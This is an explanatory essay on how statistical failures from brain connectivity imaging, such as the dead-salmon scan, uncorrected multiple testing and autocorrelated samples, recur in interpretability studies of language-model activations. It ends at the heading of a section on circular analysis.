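# What the controversies over brain connectivity imaging teach about reading the internals of language models

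## What brain scans and language-model activations measure

Functional connectivity researchers use brain imaging to record signals from many places in a living brain, look for places whose signals rise and fall together, and treat those places as parts of one network. Interpretability researchers do something similar with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and search them for patterns that would explain its output.

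Researchers have been analysing brain scans for longer than language-model activations, and from about 2009 critics found that a series of published brain results came from the analysis rather than the brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a scan in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs, lists uncorrected testing, reuse of the same data and small samples among these failures, and argues that interpretability now has its own versions. To work out which of the statistical failures of brain connectivity research recur when people analyse language-model activations, one needs to know what the two kinds of data are and how an analyst gets a "network" from each.

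### The fMRI signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, not the firing of nerve cells itself. When brain tissue becomes active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring more oxygen than the tissue consumes. Blood with and without oxygen differs magnetically, so the scanner can detect the change. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change is typically only 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline signal. It peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to die away. The scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of voxels, cubes two or three millimetres across, and records a value for each one every second or two, so each voxel has its own signal over time.

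Researchers still dispute how well this signal tracks neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues estimated oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and other tasks (*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, 2025). In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction.

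In many experiments the participant performs a task, and researchers look for voxels whose signal follows the task's timetable. In a resting-state scan the participant lies still without a task, and researchers study spontaneous fluctuations with cycles longer than ten seconds. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that interest in such scans grew once researchers came to see the brain as a set of constantly interacting regions whose activity co-varies. Because a resting scan has no timetable to check the signal against, Koc and colleagues call it highly sensitive to small head movements, which can be mistaken for connectivity.

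### From correlations to a network

Functional connectivity is the statistical association between the signals of two brain regions over time. An analyst usually starts from an atlas that divides the brain into *n* regions and averages the voxels within each, which leaves *n* signals of *m* time points. For regions *i* and *j*, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{m}(x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{j,t}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{m}(x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{m}(x_{j,t}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

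Here *x*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the signal of region *i* at time *t*, and the bar marks its average over the scan. The numerator is large when both signals tend to lie above their averages at the same moments and below them at the same moments. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation is a default more than a considered choice: Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, compared a library of 239 possible statistics for the job. It also captures only straight-line relationships, a limit that Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) examine in *Is Pearson's correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?*

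Repeating the calculation for every pair of regions fills an *n*-by-*n* matrix. With 400 regions, the matrix holds 79,800 distinct correlations. To turn it into a network, the analyst makes each region a node, chooses a threshold, discards the correlations below it, and draws the rest as links. A region with many links is called a "hub". Researchers also name groups of regions that correlate strongly with one another, such as the default mode network, whose signal typically falls when people turn to a demanding task. A link means that two regions' signals correlate above the threshold, whether or not a nerve fibre connects them.

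Independent component analysis (ICA) is another way to find networks. It treats the whole recording as a mixture of a limited number of patterns, and estimates those patterns by making them as statistically independent as possible. Each pattern has a time course and a weight for each voxel, and the voxels with the largest weights make up the network.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower is in", it computes a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" should get a high probability. The model does this computation in a stack of layers. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each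 token separately.

The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and every layer adds its output to that list. If an early layer adds information at "Tower" that marks it as a Paris landmark, later layers can read that information. Strictly, a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, with one number per token, but several of the brain-inspired studies use the word for the individual numbers in a layer's output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

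A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from GPT-2's activations, and it accounted for about half of the variation in those coordinates. This shows that the activations carry geographical information, but not whether the model uses it.

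A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The best-known latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

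Activation patching tests for cause and effect. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and again on "The Colosseum is in", then copies one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation affected the answer. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers think produces a behaviour. In this example, it might be a few attention heads and MLPs that still produce "Paris" when the rest of the model is disabled.

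### The vocabulary of testing

Claims about brains and models both use a few statistical terms. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect in question is absent, such as that the true correlation between two signals is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Effect size is the magnitude of the effect, regardless of the p-value.

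In a large sample, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. With 100 independent observations, a correlation of 0.2 has a p-value just under 0.05, and one signal accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. With 10,000 independent observations, a correlation of 0.02 has about the same p-value, but one signal accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in the other. Researchers can record a language model's activations on 10,000 tokens in seconds, although successive tokens, like successive scans, are not independent.

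A confounder is a factor other than the one under study that produces or distorts an association. Breathing is a standard example in fMRI. Breathing more deeply or shallowly changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes the width of blood vessels throughout the brain, so the fMRI signals from distant regions rise and fall together even if those regions aren't communicating. In a language model, the confounder is often in the text. If the false statements in a dataset contain "not" more often than the true ones, a probe trained to detect falsehood may detect the word "not" instead.

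### How far the two kinds of data correspond

Researchers who carry brain-imaging methods over to language models rely on a correspondence, which some of them state and others leave implicit.

| Brain imaging | Language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Neuron or latent | A voxel pools the blood supply of many thousands of cells; a neuron is one exact number; a latent is the product of a second trained network |
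| Time point | Token | Scans are seconds apart and blur into each other; tokens have an order but no duration |
| Participant | Prompt, or trained model | Prompts all go through the same model; separately trained models share no anatomy |

Given this correspondence, the same correlation formula applies to language models. Zheng and colleagues compute it for every pair of neurons in a layer, using tokens in place of time points, and drop the weak correlations to get a sparser network. GPT-2 has 768 neurons per layer, which give 294,528 pairs, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, which give about 13 million. A linear probe trained on the full correlation matrices predicted how well GPT-2 would predict a text. On texts not used to train it, the probe explained 85% of the variation, while a probe trained on the activations themselves explained 40%. The two probes are not quite comparable, because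 the matrix supplies hundreds of times as many inputs as the activations.

The mismatch between the two kinds of data is clearest in the time-point row. To relate model activations to scans of people listening to a story, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, had to average the activations over all the tokens that fell within one scan, then spread the result over several seconds to imitate the slow response of the blood. The data also differ in scale. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, put the usual limit for ICA on brain data at about 100,000 voxels, while a model of ordinary size can have millions of neurons, so they ran the method one layer at a time.

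The participant row matters most for what a study can conclude. A hundred prompts given to one model resemble a hundred scans of one person, and support conclusions about that model only. Treating trained models as the participants raises a different problem. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting copied models, compares model families to distinct species rather than to individuals of one species. It matched ICA networks between pairs of models by how similar the networks' activity was over the same text. Pairs with a common origin scored 0.46 or more, and unrelated pairs scored 0.17 to 0.38. Each score is the largest of 4,096 correlations, which helps explain why even unrelated models score well above zero.

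Language-model researchers have two advantages over brain researchers. Anyone with a model's weights can disable any neuron and rerun the test, which brain researchers can seldom do with a chosen set of cells in a healthy volunteer. Activations also contain no scanner noise, because the same model given the same text computes the same numbers, apart from rounding, so any spurious pattern has to come from the texts, the architecture or the analysis.

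### A search for functional networks in three models

Before developing their pruning and copy-detection methods, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models contain functional networks. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, they recorded the MLP outputs of every layer in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B while the models processed news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. If each output number counts as a neuron, GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons and ChatGLM3 has 114,688.

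The researchers stacked the recordings from 100 texts of each kind, as brain researchers stack participants, and used ICA to extract ten networks as templates. Then they ran ICA on each of 100 further texts separately and counted how often the templates reappeared. They treated two networks as the same if their overlap, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, exceeded 0.2. Two networks of 30 neurons each must share at least 11 to pass this test. The researchers justified the cut-off by their experience with brain data, where networks above it look reasonably similar to the eye.

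Matching the templates against fresh texts was a strength of the design. GPT-2 produced 2,716 matches across the four kinds of text. Qwen2.5 produced 648, most of them from a few templates. ChatGLM3 produced 19, and 34 of its 40 combinations of template and text type had no match. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components per text are too few to recover them. That may be right, but they did not test it, and until someone does, the claim that networks recur across different inputs rests largely on GPT-2.

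Next they disabled the networks. On AG News, a task of sorting news items by topic, GPT-2 scored 86.1% intact and 55.6% without its ten networks, which together held less than 2% of its neurons. With a random 15% of its neurons disabled, it still scored 84.9%. Removing a single network of 36 neurons lowered the score to 57.5%, while removing any one of six others lowered it by less than three points. Qwen2.5 without its ten networks scored zero on five of seven tasks. Guessing would score about 50% on the tasks with only two possible answers, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. This result is better evidence that all output depends on these neurons than that the networks are specialised. Scores for random removal are available only for GPT-2.

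The reverse experiment kept only the neurons in the networks and disabled everything else. With about a tenth of its neurons, ChatGLM3 scored 90.4% on AG News, compared with 91.3% when intact.

These interventions show that the selected neurons matter, but not that they matter because they form networks, since random neurons are a weak comparison. All three models are transformers, which commonly have a few neurons whose values are far larger than the rest. ICA can give such neurons large weights in many components simply because they vary so much. In its later pruning study, the group first rescaled every neuron to equal variance, but the original study describes no such step. Zheng and colleagues made a stricter comparison by disabling 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models and testing the models on a broad multiple-choice exam. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy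 by less than 1%, while disabling the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%. Disabling the hubs of the correlation network lowered it by between 45% and 70%, depending on the model. High activity alone therefore accounts for much of the loss, though in these models network position added to it.

Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the 2,716 matches in GPT-2. They give neither a significance test nor a count from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so their results don't show how many of the matches depend on anything the model learned.

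## Thousands of tests on measurements that are not independent

A count such as the 2,716 network matches in GPT-2 is hard to judge without an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. Brain researchers have the same difficulty with voxels. They usually run a separate statistical test on each one, and at any fixed threshold some voxels pass even though nothing relevant is happening in them. In the best-known demonstration, voxels passed in a scan of a dead fish.

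### The dead salmon

In early 2008, Craig Bennett and George Wolford of Dartmouth College were preparing a talk about false positives in fMRI, and Bennett suggested running a scan of a dead salmon through the usual software. He expected a few stray voxels to pass the statistical threshold. As he recalled in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), he was surprised that three of them lay side by side along the midline of the fish's brain.

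Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) presented the result on a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. As they would with a human volunteer, they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. In the later journal version, the photographs came in 12 blocks of ten seconds, each followed by 12 seconds of rest, and the scanner recorded 140 images in just under six minutes.

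For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal was higher during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels in the search, 16 passed. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity, and a smaller group lay in the spinal column. The researchers then repeated the analysis with each of two standard corrections for the number of tests, and no voxel passed at an error rate of 5% or 25%.

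At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives, and the salmon had twice that many. Two features of the analysis could explain the excess. The software had blurred each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tended to come in clumps, and their number varied more than it would among independent voxels. The researchers also did not correct for the similarity of successive images, and this omission can make p-values too small.

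The threshold was realistic. Soares and colleagues describe an uncorrected p-value of 0.001 as the common standard in early fMRI studies, though with 100,000 voxels, about 100 would pass it by chance. Researchers often added a minimum cluster size, as the salmon team did. Bennett and colleagues objected that researchers used the same cut-offs whether they searched 15,000 voxels or 45,000, so a reader couldn't know what share of the reported voxels were false positives.

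### Two error rates and how to limit them

The family-wise error rate is the probability of getting at least one false positive anywhere in a set of tests. If there are no real effects and the *m* tests are independent, each with a threshold of *α*, it equals

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

At a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive passes 50% with 14 independent tests and reaches 99.4% with 100. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. A researcher who reports 200 voxels at a false discovery rate of 5% should expect about ten of them to be false positives.

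The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate. The researcher chooses an acceptable rate, usually 5%, divides it by the number of tests, and accepts only p-values at or below the result. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the new threshold would be about 0.000006. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

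The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict procedure in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* a cut-off of *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its own cut-off.
4. Accept that result and all those ranked before it.

Here is an invented example with ten tests and *q* set to 0.05.

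| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.210 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Without correction, six results pass. With Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.005, only the first does. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, including the third, which is above its own cut-off but ranks before the fifth, which meets its cut-off. The reasoning is that ten tests at a threshold of 0.024 should give about 0.24 false positives by chance, so the estimated false share among the five accepted results is just under 5%.

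The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each of three layers of GPT-2, and tests all 73,728 latents for a difference between true and false statements. If no latent were related to truth, about 3,686 would have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0000007. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold depends on the data. If 500 latents pass, the highest p-value among them can be at most 0.00034, and at that threshold about 25 of the 500 would pass by chance.

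When there is no real effect, every accepted result is false. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% then also limits the probability of accepting even one result to 5%, which is why both corrections could remove the apparent brain activity in the salmon.

### Correlated tests and correlated observations

In this kind of data, the number of tests is easy to confuse with the number of independent observations. A comparison of 20 people's scans might involve 50,000 tests, one for each voxel, but it has only 20 independent observations. Correlation among the tests has different consequences from correlation among the observations.

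Neighbouring voxels are heavily correlated, partly because researchers deliberately blur the images. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, calculated that when the blur is twice as wide as a voxel, more than 90% of each voxel's signal comes from its neighbours. Fifty thousand tests on such data give far fewer independent chances of error, so Bonferroni is stricter than necessary and real effects go undetected. fMRI researchers therefore often count "resels", blocks about as large as the blur, instead of voxels. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A version that holds for any correlation divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, or about 11.8 for 73,728 latents.

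Correlation among the observations is a more serious problem. If a researcher treats 200 correlated measurements as independent, each p-value is too small. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests doesn't fix this, because that correction relies on the p-values being accurate.

### Resting scans as a test of the software

You can learn how often an analysis produces false positives by running it on data that contain no effect. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a small example from 2009. Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues compared men and women during a language task and found 13 brain regions that differed. They then shuffled the participants into mixed-sex groups and found 14 regions that differed between those groups.

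Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson did this on a much larger scale in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015). They downloaded resting-state scans of 396 healthy people from Beijing and Cambridge and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. They used four imaginary timetables, one of which alternated 30 seconds of activity with 30 seconds of rest. Nobody had followed any timetable, so any activation that matched one was false. The researchers drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and ran nearly two million analyses with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reported three million. The family-wise error rate, which is the share of analyses with at least one significant result, should have been 5%.

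Tests of single voxels met this standard, with error rates at or below 5%, but tests of clusters often did not. In a cluster test, the researcher keeps all voxels with p-values below a chosen limit, the cluster-defining threshold, then checks whether any group of adjacent remaining voxels is larger than noise would produce. Many researchers prefer cluster tests because they detect weak but extended activity. The table combines the error rates summarised in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) with details from Eklund and colleagues on FLAME1 (an alternative method within FSL), permutation and researchers' choice of threshold.

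| Method | Error rate, threshold 0.01 | Error rate, threshold 0.001 | Default threshold | Studies using 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Mostly 20–40% | Mostly 5–15% | 0.001 | About 5% |
| FSL, ordinary method | Mostly 20–40% | Mostly 5–15% | 0.01 | About 65% of all FSL studies |
| AFNI | Mostly 20–40% | Mostly 5–15% | None | About 15% |
| FSL, FLAME1 method | Often below 5% | Often far below 5% | 0.01 | Included above |
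| Permutation, two groups | About 5% | About 5% | – | – |

The packages performed much alike, and the threshold mattered most. A researcher who accepted FSL's default threshold ran a far higher risk of error than one who accepted SPM's. FLAME1 performed well partly because of the data used to test it. It estimates how much people's true responses differ, and in these data they didn't differ at all, so it overestimated the variation and was too conservative. With task data, in which true responses do differ, its error rate matched that of FSL's ordinary method.

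Eklund and colleagues also tested a popular rule of thumb, which requires a p-value below 0.001 for each voxel and a cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres. Except with FLAME1, between 50% and 90% of the analyses produced at least one such cluster. The salmon's cluster measured 81 cubic millimetres and would also have met the rule.

The cluster tests failed because they made false assumptions about spatial correlation. SPM and FSL use random field theory, a branch of mathematics that predicts how large clusters get in smooth noise. Their formula assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve, which drops quickly to almost nothing. In real scans the correlation has a long tail, so distant voxels still vary together a little, and noise produces large clusters more often than the formula predicts. The tail matters most for large clusters, which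 are the kind a lenient threshold yields. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but it is smoother in some places. False clusters were most frequent in those places, especially in the posterior cingulate cortex, which connectivity researchers regard as a hub of the default mode network.

During this work the researchers found a 15-year-old programming error in AFNI. The error featured prominently in the press, but its effect was small. When Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, repeated the simulations with and without the error, the false-positive rates typically differed by no more than three to five percentage points at the 0.01 threshold and one or two at 0.001.

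### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids the assumption about spatial correlation. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels, repeats the analysis, and records the size of the largest cluster. After several thousand shuffles, the researcher knows how large the largest cluster gets by chance in these scans, and accepts a cluster found with the original labels only if it is larger than 95% of those. Each person's brain map stays whole, so the shuffled data have the same spatial correlation as the original data. Using the largest cluster from each shuffle also corrects for the number of tests.

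On real task data, the choice of method could change the conclusion. In a study of word and object processing, one cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 with FSL's standard method and 0.249 with a permutation test.

Permutation was less reliable for a single group. With no group labels to shuffle, the researcher randomly flips the sign of some people's maps, which is valid only if errors are symmetric around zero. Cox and colleagues pointed out that error rates reached 40% in the worst case. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced the problem mainly to large veins, such as the one along the top of the brain, whose signal happened to follow the imaginary timetable in many people. Error rates fell to about 5% when they removed such artefacts with an ICA-based cleaning program and tested for decreases as well as increases. For scans from a third site, Oulu,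 this worked only after they retrained the program on that site's scans.

### How many papers, and the replies

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. Nichols came to regret the number and published a better estimate on a research group's blog, in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient, which leaves about 3,500 papers. Another 13,000 or so had made no correction at all, a worse problem than the one the study had found. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed. In 2018 the researchers revised the estimate again, to about 2,500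 out of 23,000 papers.

The highest error rate in the published study, 70%, is the probability of reporting at least one false cluster when there is no real effect. It is not the share of published activations that are false. A study with a strong real effect may report five true clusters and one false one. Cox and colleagues called the emphasis on the maximum rate "unnecessarily alarmist" and argued for reporting typical values.

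Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, read the same results as an endorsement of their method. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) argues that cluster tests fail only at lenient thresholds, where the theory was never guaranteed to be accurate, and that the standard threshold of 0.001 is usually strict enough. They also called it a mistake to give every person the same imaginary timetable, because any trend common to all scans, such as the scanner settling at the start, could then look like activation. When they repeated the two-group analysis at 0.001, they found acceptable error rates.

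In their 2018 study, Eklund and colleagues answered the point about timetables by giving each person a different random one, and the error rates were no lower. A difference in voxel size also complicates the repeat analysis. Flandin and Friston used voxels three millimetres wide, while the original study used two. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) resampled resting scans of 47 people to progressively smaller voxels. Resampling adds no information, since the software only interpolates between existing values. Yet the corrected p-values fell systematically, to less than half their original values on average, and false positives increased.

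Daniel Kessler, Mike Angstadt and Chandra Sripada asked which published clusters a reader could still trust. In a letter printed alongside Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2017), they reanalysed task data with permutation and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Nearly all clusters found at the 0.001 threshold survived, but those found at 0.01 survived reliably only if their original corrected p-value was below 0.00001. This fits what both sides had reported, that the standard method is roughly sound at the strict threshold and unsound at the lenient one. They disagreed mostly about how to describe this.

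### Slow signals that seem to move together

Autocorrelation in time is the correlation of a signal with its own earlier values. fMRI signals are autocorrelated because the blood response is slow, so each value closely resembles the one before. During a scan of a few minutes, a slow signal makes only a few large swings, and two unrelated slow signals can easily share most of them by chance. Because each swing lasts for many time points, the chance match looks like a long run of agreement.

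The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would leave as much room for chance correlation as the actual data do. For two unrelated signals of *N* time points, a standard approximation, which goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett, is

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

where *ρ*<sub>*x*</sub>(*k*) and *ρ*<sub>*y*</sub>(*k*) are the correlations of each signal with itself *k* steps earlier. The formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, so the problem arises only if both signals are slow. If each autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor per step, *a* for one signal and *b* for the other, the formula reduces to approximately *N*(1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*).

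If a scan has 200 time points and each region's signal has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 21. A researcher who assumes 200 independent observations will call any correlation stronger than 0.14 significant at the 0.05 level, but with only 21, about half of all unrelated pairs exceed that. In a network of 400 regions, about half of the 79,800 possible links would be "significant" even if no two regions were related. A Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this. If the 200 points were independent, a correlation of 0.45 would have a p-value of about 0.00000000002, which easily passes the corrected threshold. With 21 effective observations, its p-value is about 0.04, and more than 3,000 unrelated pairs would be expected to have a correlation at least that strong.

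In an earlier study, Eklund and other Swedish researchers applied SPM to 1,484 resting scans, one person at a time, and got false positives in up to 70% of analyses. They concluded that SPM's model of noise over time was too simple. The sampling rate mattered most. A scanner that takes an image every second records more time points than one that takes an image every three seconds, but successive points are more alike. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson were surprised to find that the effect carried over to some extent into group studies.

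A researcher who permutes the time points of a single scan destroys their autocorrelation, and so compares a slowly varying real signal with rapidly varying shuffled ones. Eklund and colleagues therefore consider permutation safer in group studies, where the researcher shuffles people rather than time points, and the people are independent of one another.

### Searches through layers, heads and latents

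Language models offer even more places to look than brains do. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and patching its residual stream at every layer and position of a ten-token prompt requires 120 comparisons. In the neuron networks that Zheng and colleagues built, one layer of GPT-2 has 294,528 pairs, of which about 14,700 would pass an uncorrected 0.05 threshold by chance. In one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, about 655,000 pairs would pass by chance.

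*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a language-model counterpart to the salmon scan. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated every component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after either Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

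A missing correction for multiple tests isn't always a study's weak point. Liu and colleagues applied none when they counted 2,716 recurring networks in GPT-2, but chance overlap can't explain that number. Two random sets of 30 neurons out of 9,216 share 0.1 neurons on average, and the matching rule required 11 shared neurons. No realistic number of comparisons would produce such a match if all neurons were equally likely to be chosen. The matches could still come from a few neurons with extreme values, which ICA might pick out in every text, and a correction for multiple tests wouldn't rule that out.

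*FNF*, the 2026 method for detecting copied models, accounts for the number of comparisons without a formula. It runs unrelated pairs of models through the same search of 4,096 correlations as a suspected copy, so the search inflates their scores too. Comparing the suspected copy's score with theirs follows the same logic as comparing a real cluster with the largest cluster from each shuffle.

Researchers could also apply that logic to sparse autoencoders by shuffling the labels "true" and "false" among the statements and rerunning the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with *B* such random draws the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. Testing each of 73,728 latents separately with a Bonferroni correction would take about 1.5 million draws. If the researchers record only the strongest correlation from each draw, 20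 are enough to test whether the best latent beats chance, though a few thousand would give a more precise p-value.

### Tokens from one document, prompts from one template

Tokens resemble time points in that each depends on those before it, and all the tokens of a document also share its subject and style. A researcher who collects 10,000 tokens from 20 film reviews, and looks for latents that separate positive reviews from negative ones, has somewhere between 20 and 10,000 independent observations. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for such clustered data. If each document supplies *c* tokens, and the activations of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of *ρ*, then

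$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

With 500 tokens per review and a correlation of only 0.1 between tokens within each review, the 10,000 tokens carry as much information as 196 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much as 40. Suppose a latent responds to courtroom dramas, and two of the three in the sample happened to get good reviews. The latent will appear to detect positive reviews, and the 1,500 tokens from those three reviews will make the result look certain.

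The random-BERT demonstration avoids this error by averaging the activations over each text, so 300 texts give 300 observations. The error is more likely to affect the networks of Zheng and colleagues, who compute correlations across the tokens of a single text. Some links in any one network may therefore be accidents of that text. Their main finding is still fairly reliable, because the probe predicted GPT-2's performance on texts that were not in the probe's training data, and accidental links would have made that harder.

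Prompts built from a template are not independent either, though this is harder to notice. The template "The [landmark] is in" and a list of 500 landmarks yield 500 prompts. These are reasonable evidence about how the model completes that sentence, but they are closer to a single observation for the broader claim that a certain attention head retrieves locations, because the head may be responding to the position of the landmark's name or to the words "is in". Suppose instead that a researcher uses ten templates with 100 landmarks each. If the head's effect varies mainly from template to template, the uncertainty of the average depends on the number of templates, and is about ten times as large as it would be if all 1,000 prompts were independent.

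Researchers who shuffle labels or resample data should keep each document or template together as one unit, as Eklund and colleagues did with each person's data in their permutation test. A claim about many kinds of sentence therefore requires many templates, and adding landmarks cannot make up for having only two templates.

### Whether significance matters when data are plentiful

Some researchers may object that these concerns are irrelevant to language models. A brain study with 20 participants needs a statistical test to separate signal from noise, but a model can process a million texts overnight. With that much data, almost any difference is statistically significant, so its size is more informative. Brown and Behrmann similarly urged fMRI researchers to rely more on effect sizes and confidence intervals than on p-values.

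The arithmetic partly supports the objection. The figures below are for a search through 73,728 latents, which are treated for simplicity as independent and roughly normally distributed.

| Independent texts | Correlation needed, p below 0.05 | Correlation needed after Bonferroni | Typical strongest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
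| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 independent texts, a latent passes even a Bonferroni-corrected test if its correlation with the label is 0.05, which accounts for only 0.25% of the variation. A significance test therefore removes hardly anything except pure noise, and a researcher who wants latents that matter has to set a minimum effect size. Some claims need no test. If the claim is about the capitals of the 50 American states and the researcher has tried all 50, there is no larger population to generalise to.

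But the first column counts independent texts, and the objection usually rests on a count of tokens or prompts. The 10,000 tokens from 20 reviews may belong in the top row, where the strongest of 73,728 meaningless latents would typically correlate with the label at 0.82. A rule based only on effect size would accept that correlation. The size of an effect is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards its uncorrected correlations as the easy case, and effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network as the harder one.

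So a large dataset makes the p-value less informative only if it contains many of the relevant unit, whether that is documents, templates or models. When it contains few, the effect size of the best latent tends to be partly inflated by chance, because the search picked it as the largest of tens of thousands of estimates.

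## Circular analysis: choosing and testing on the same data

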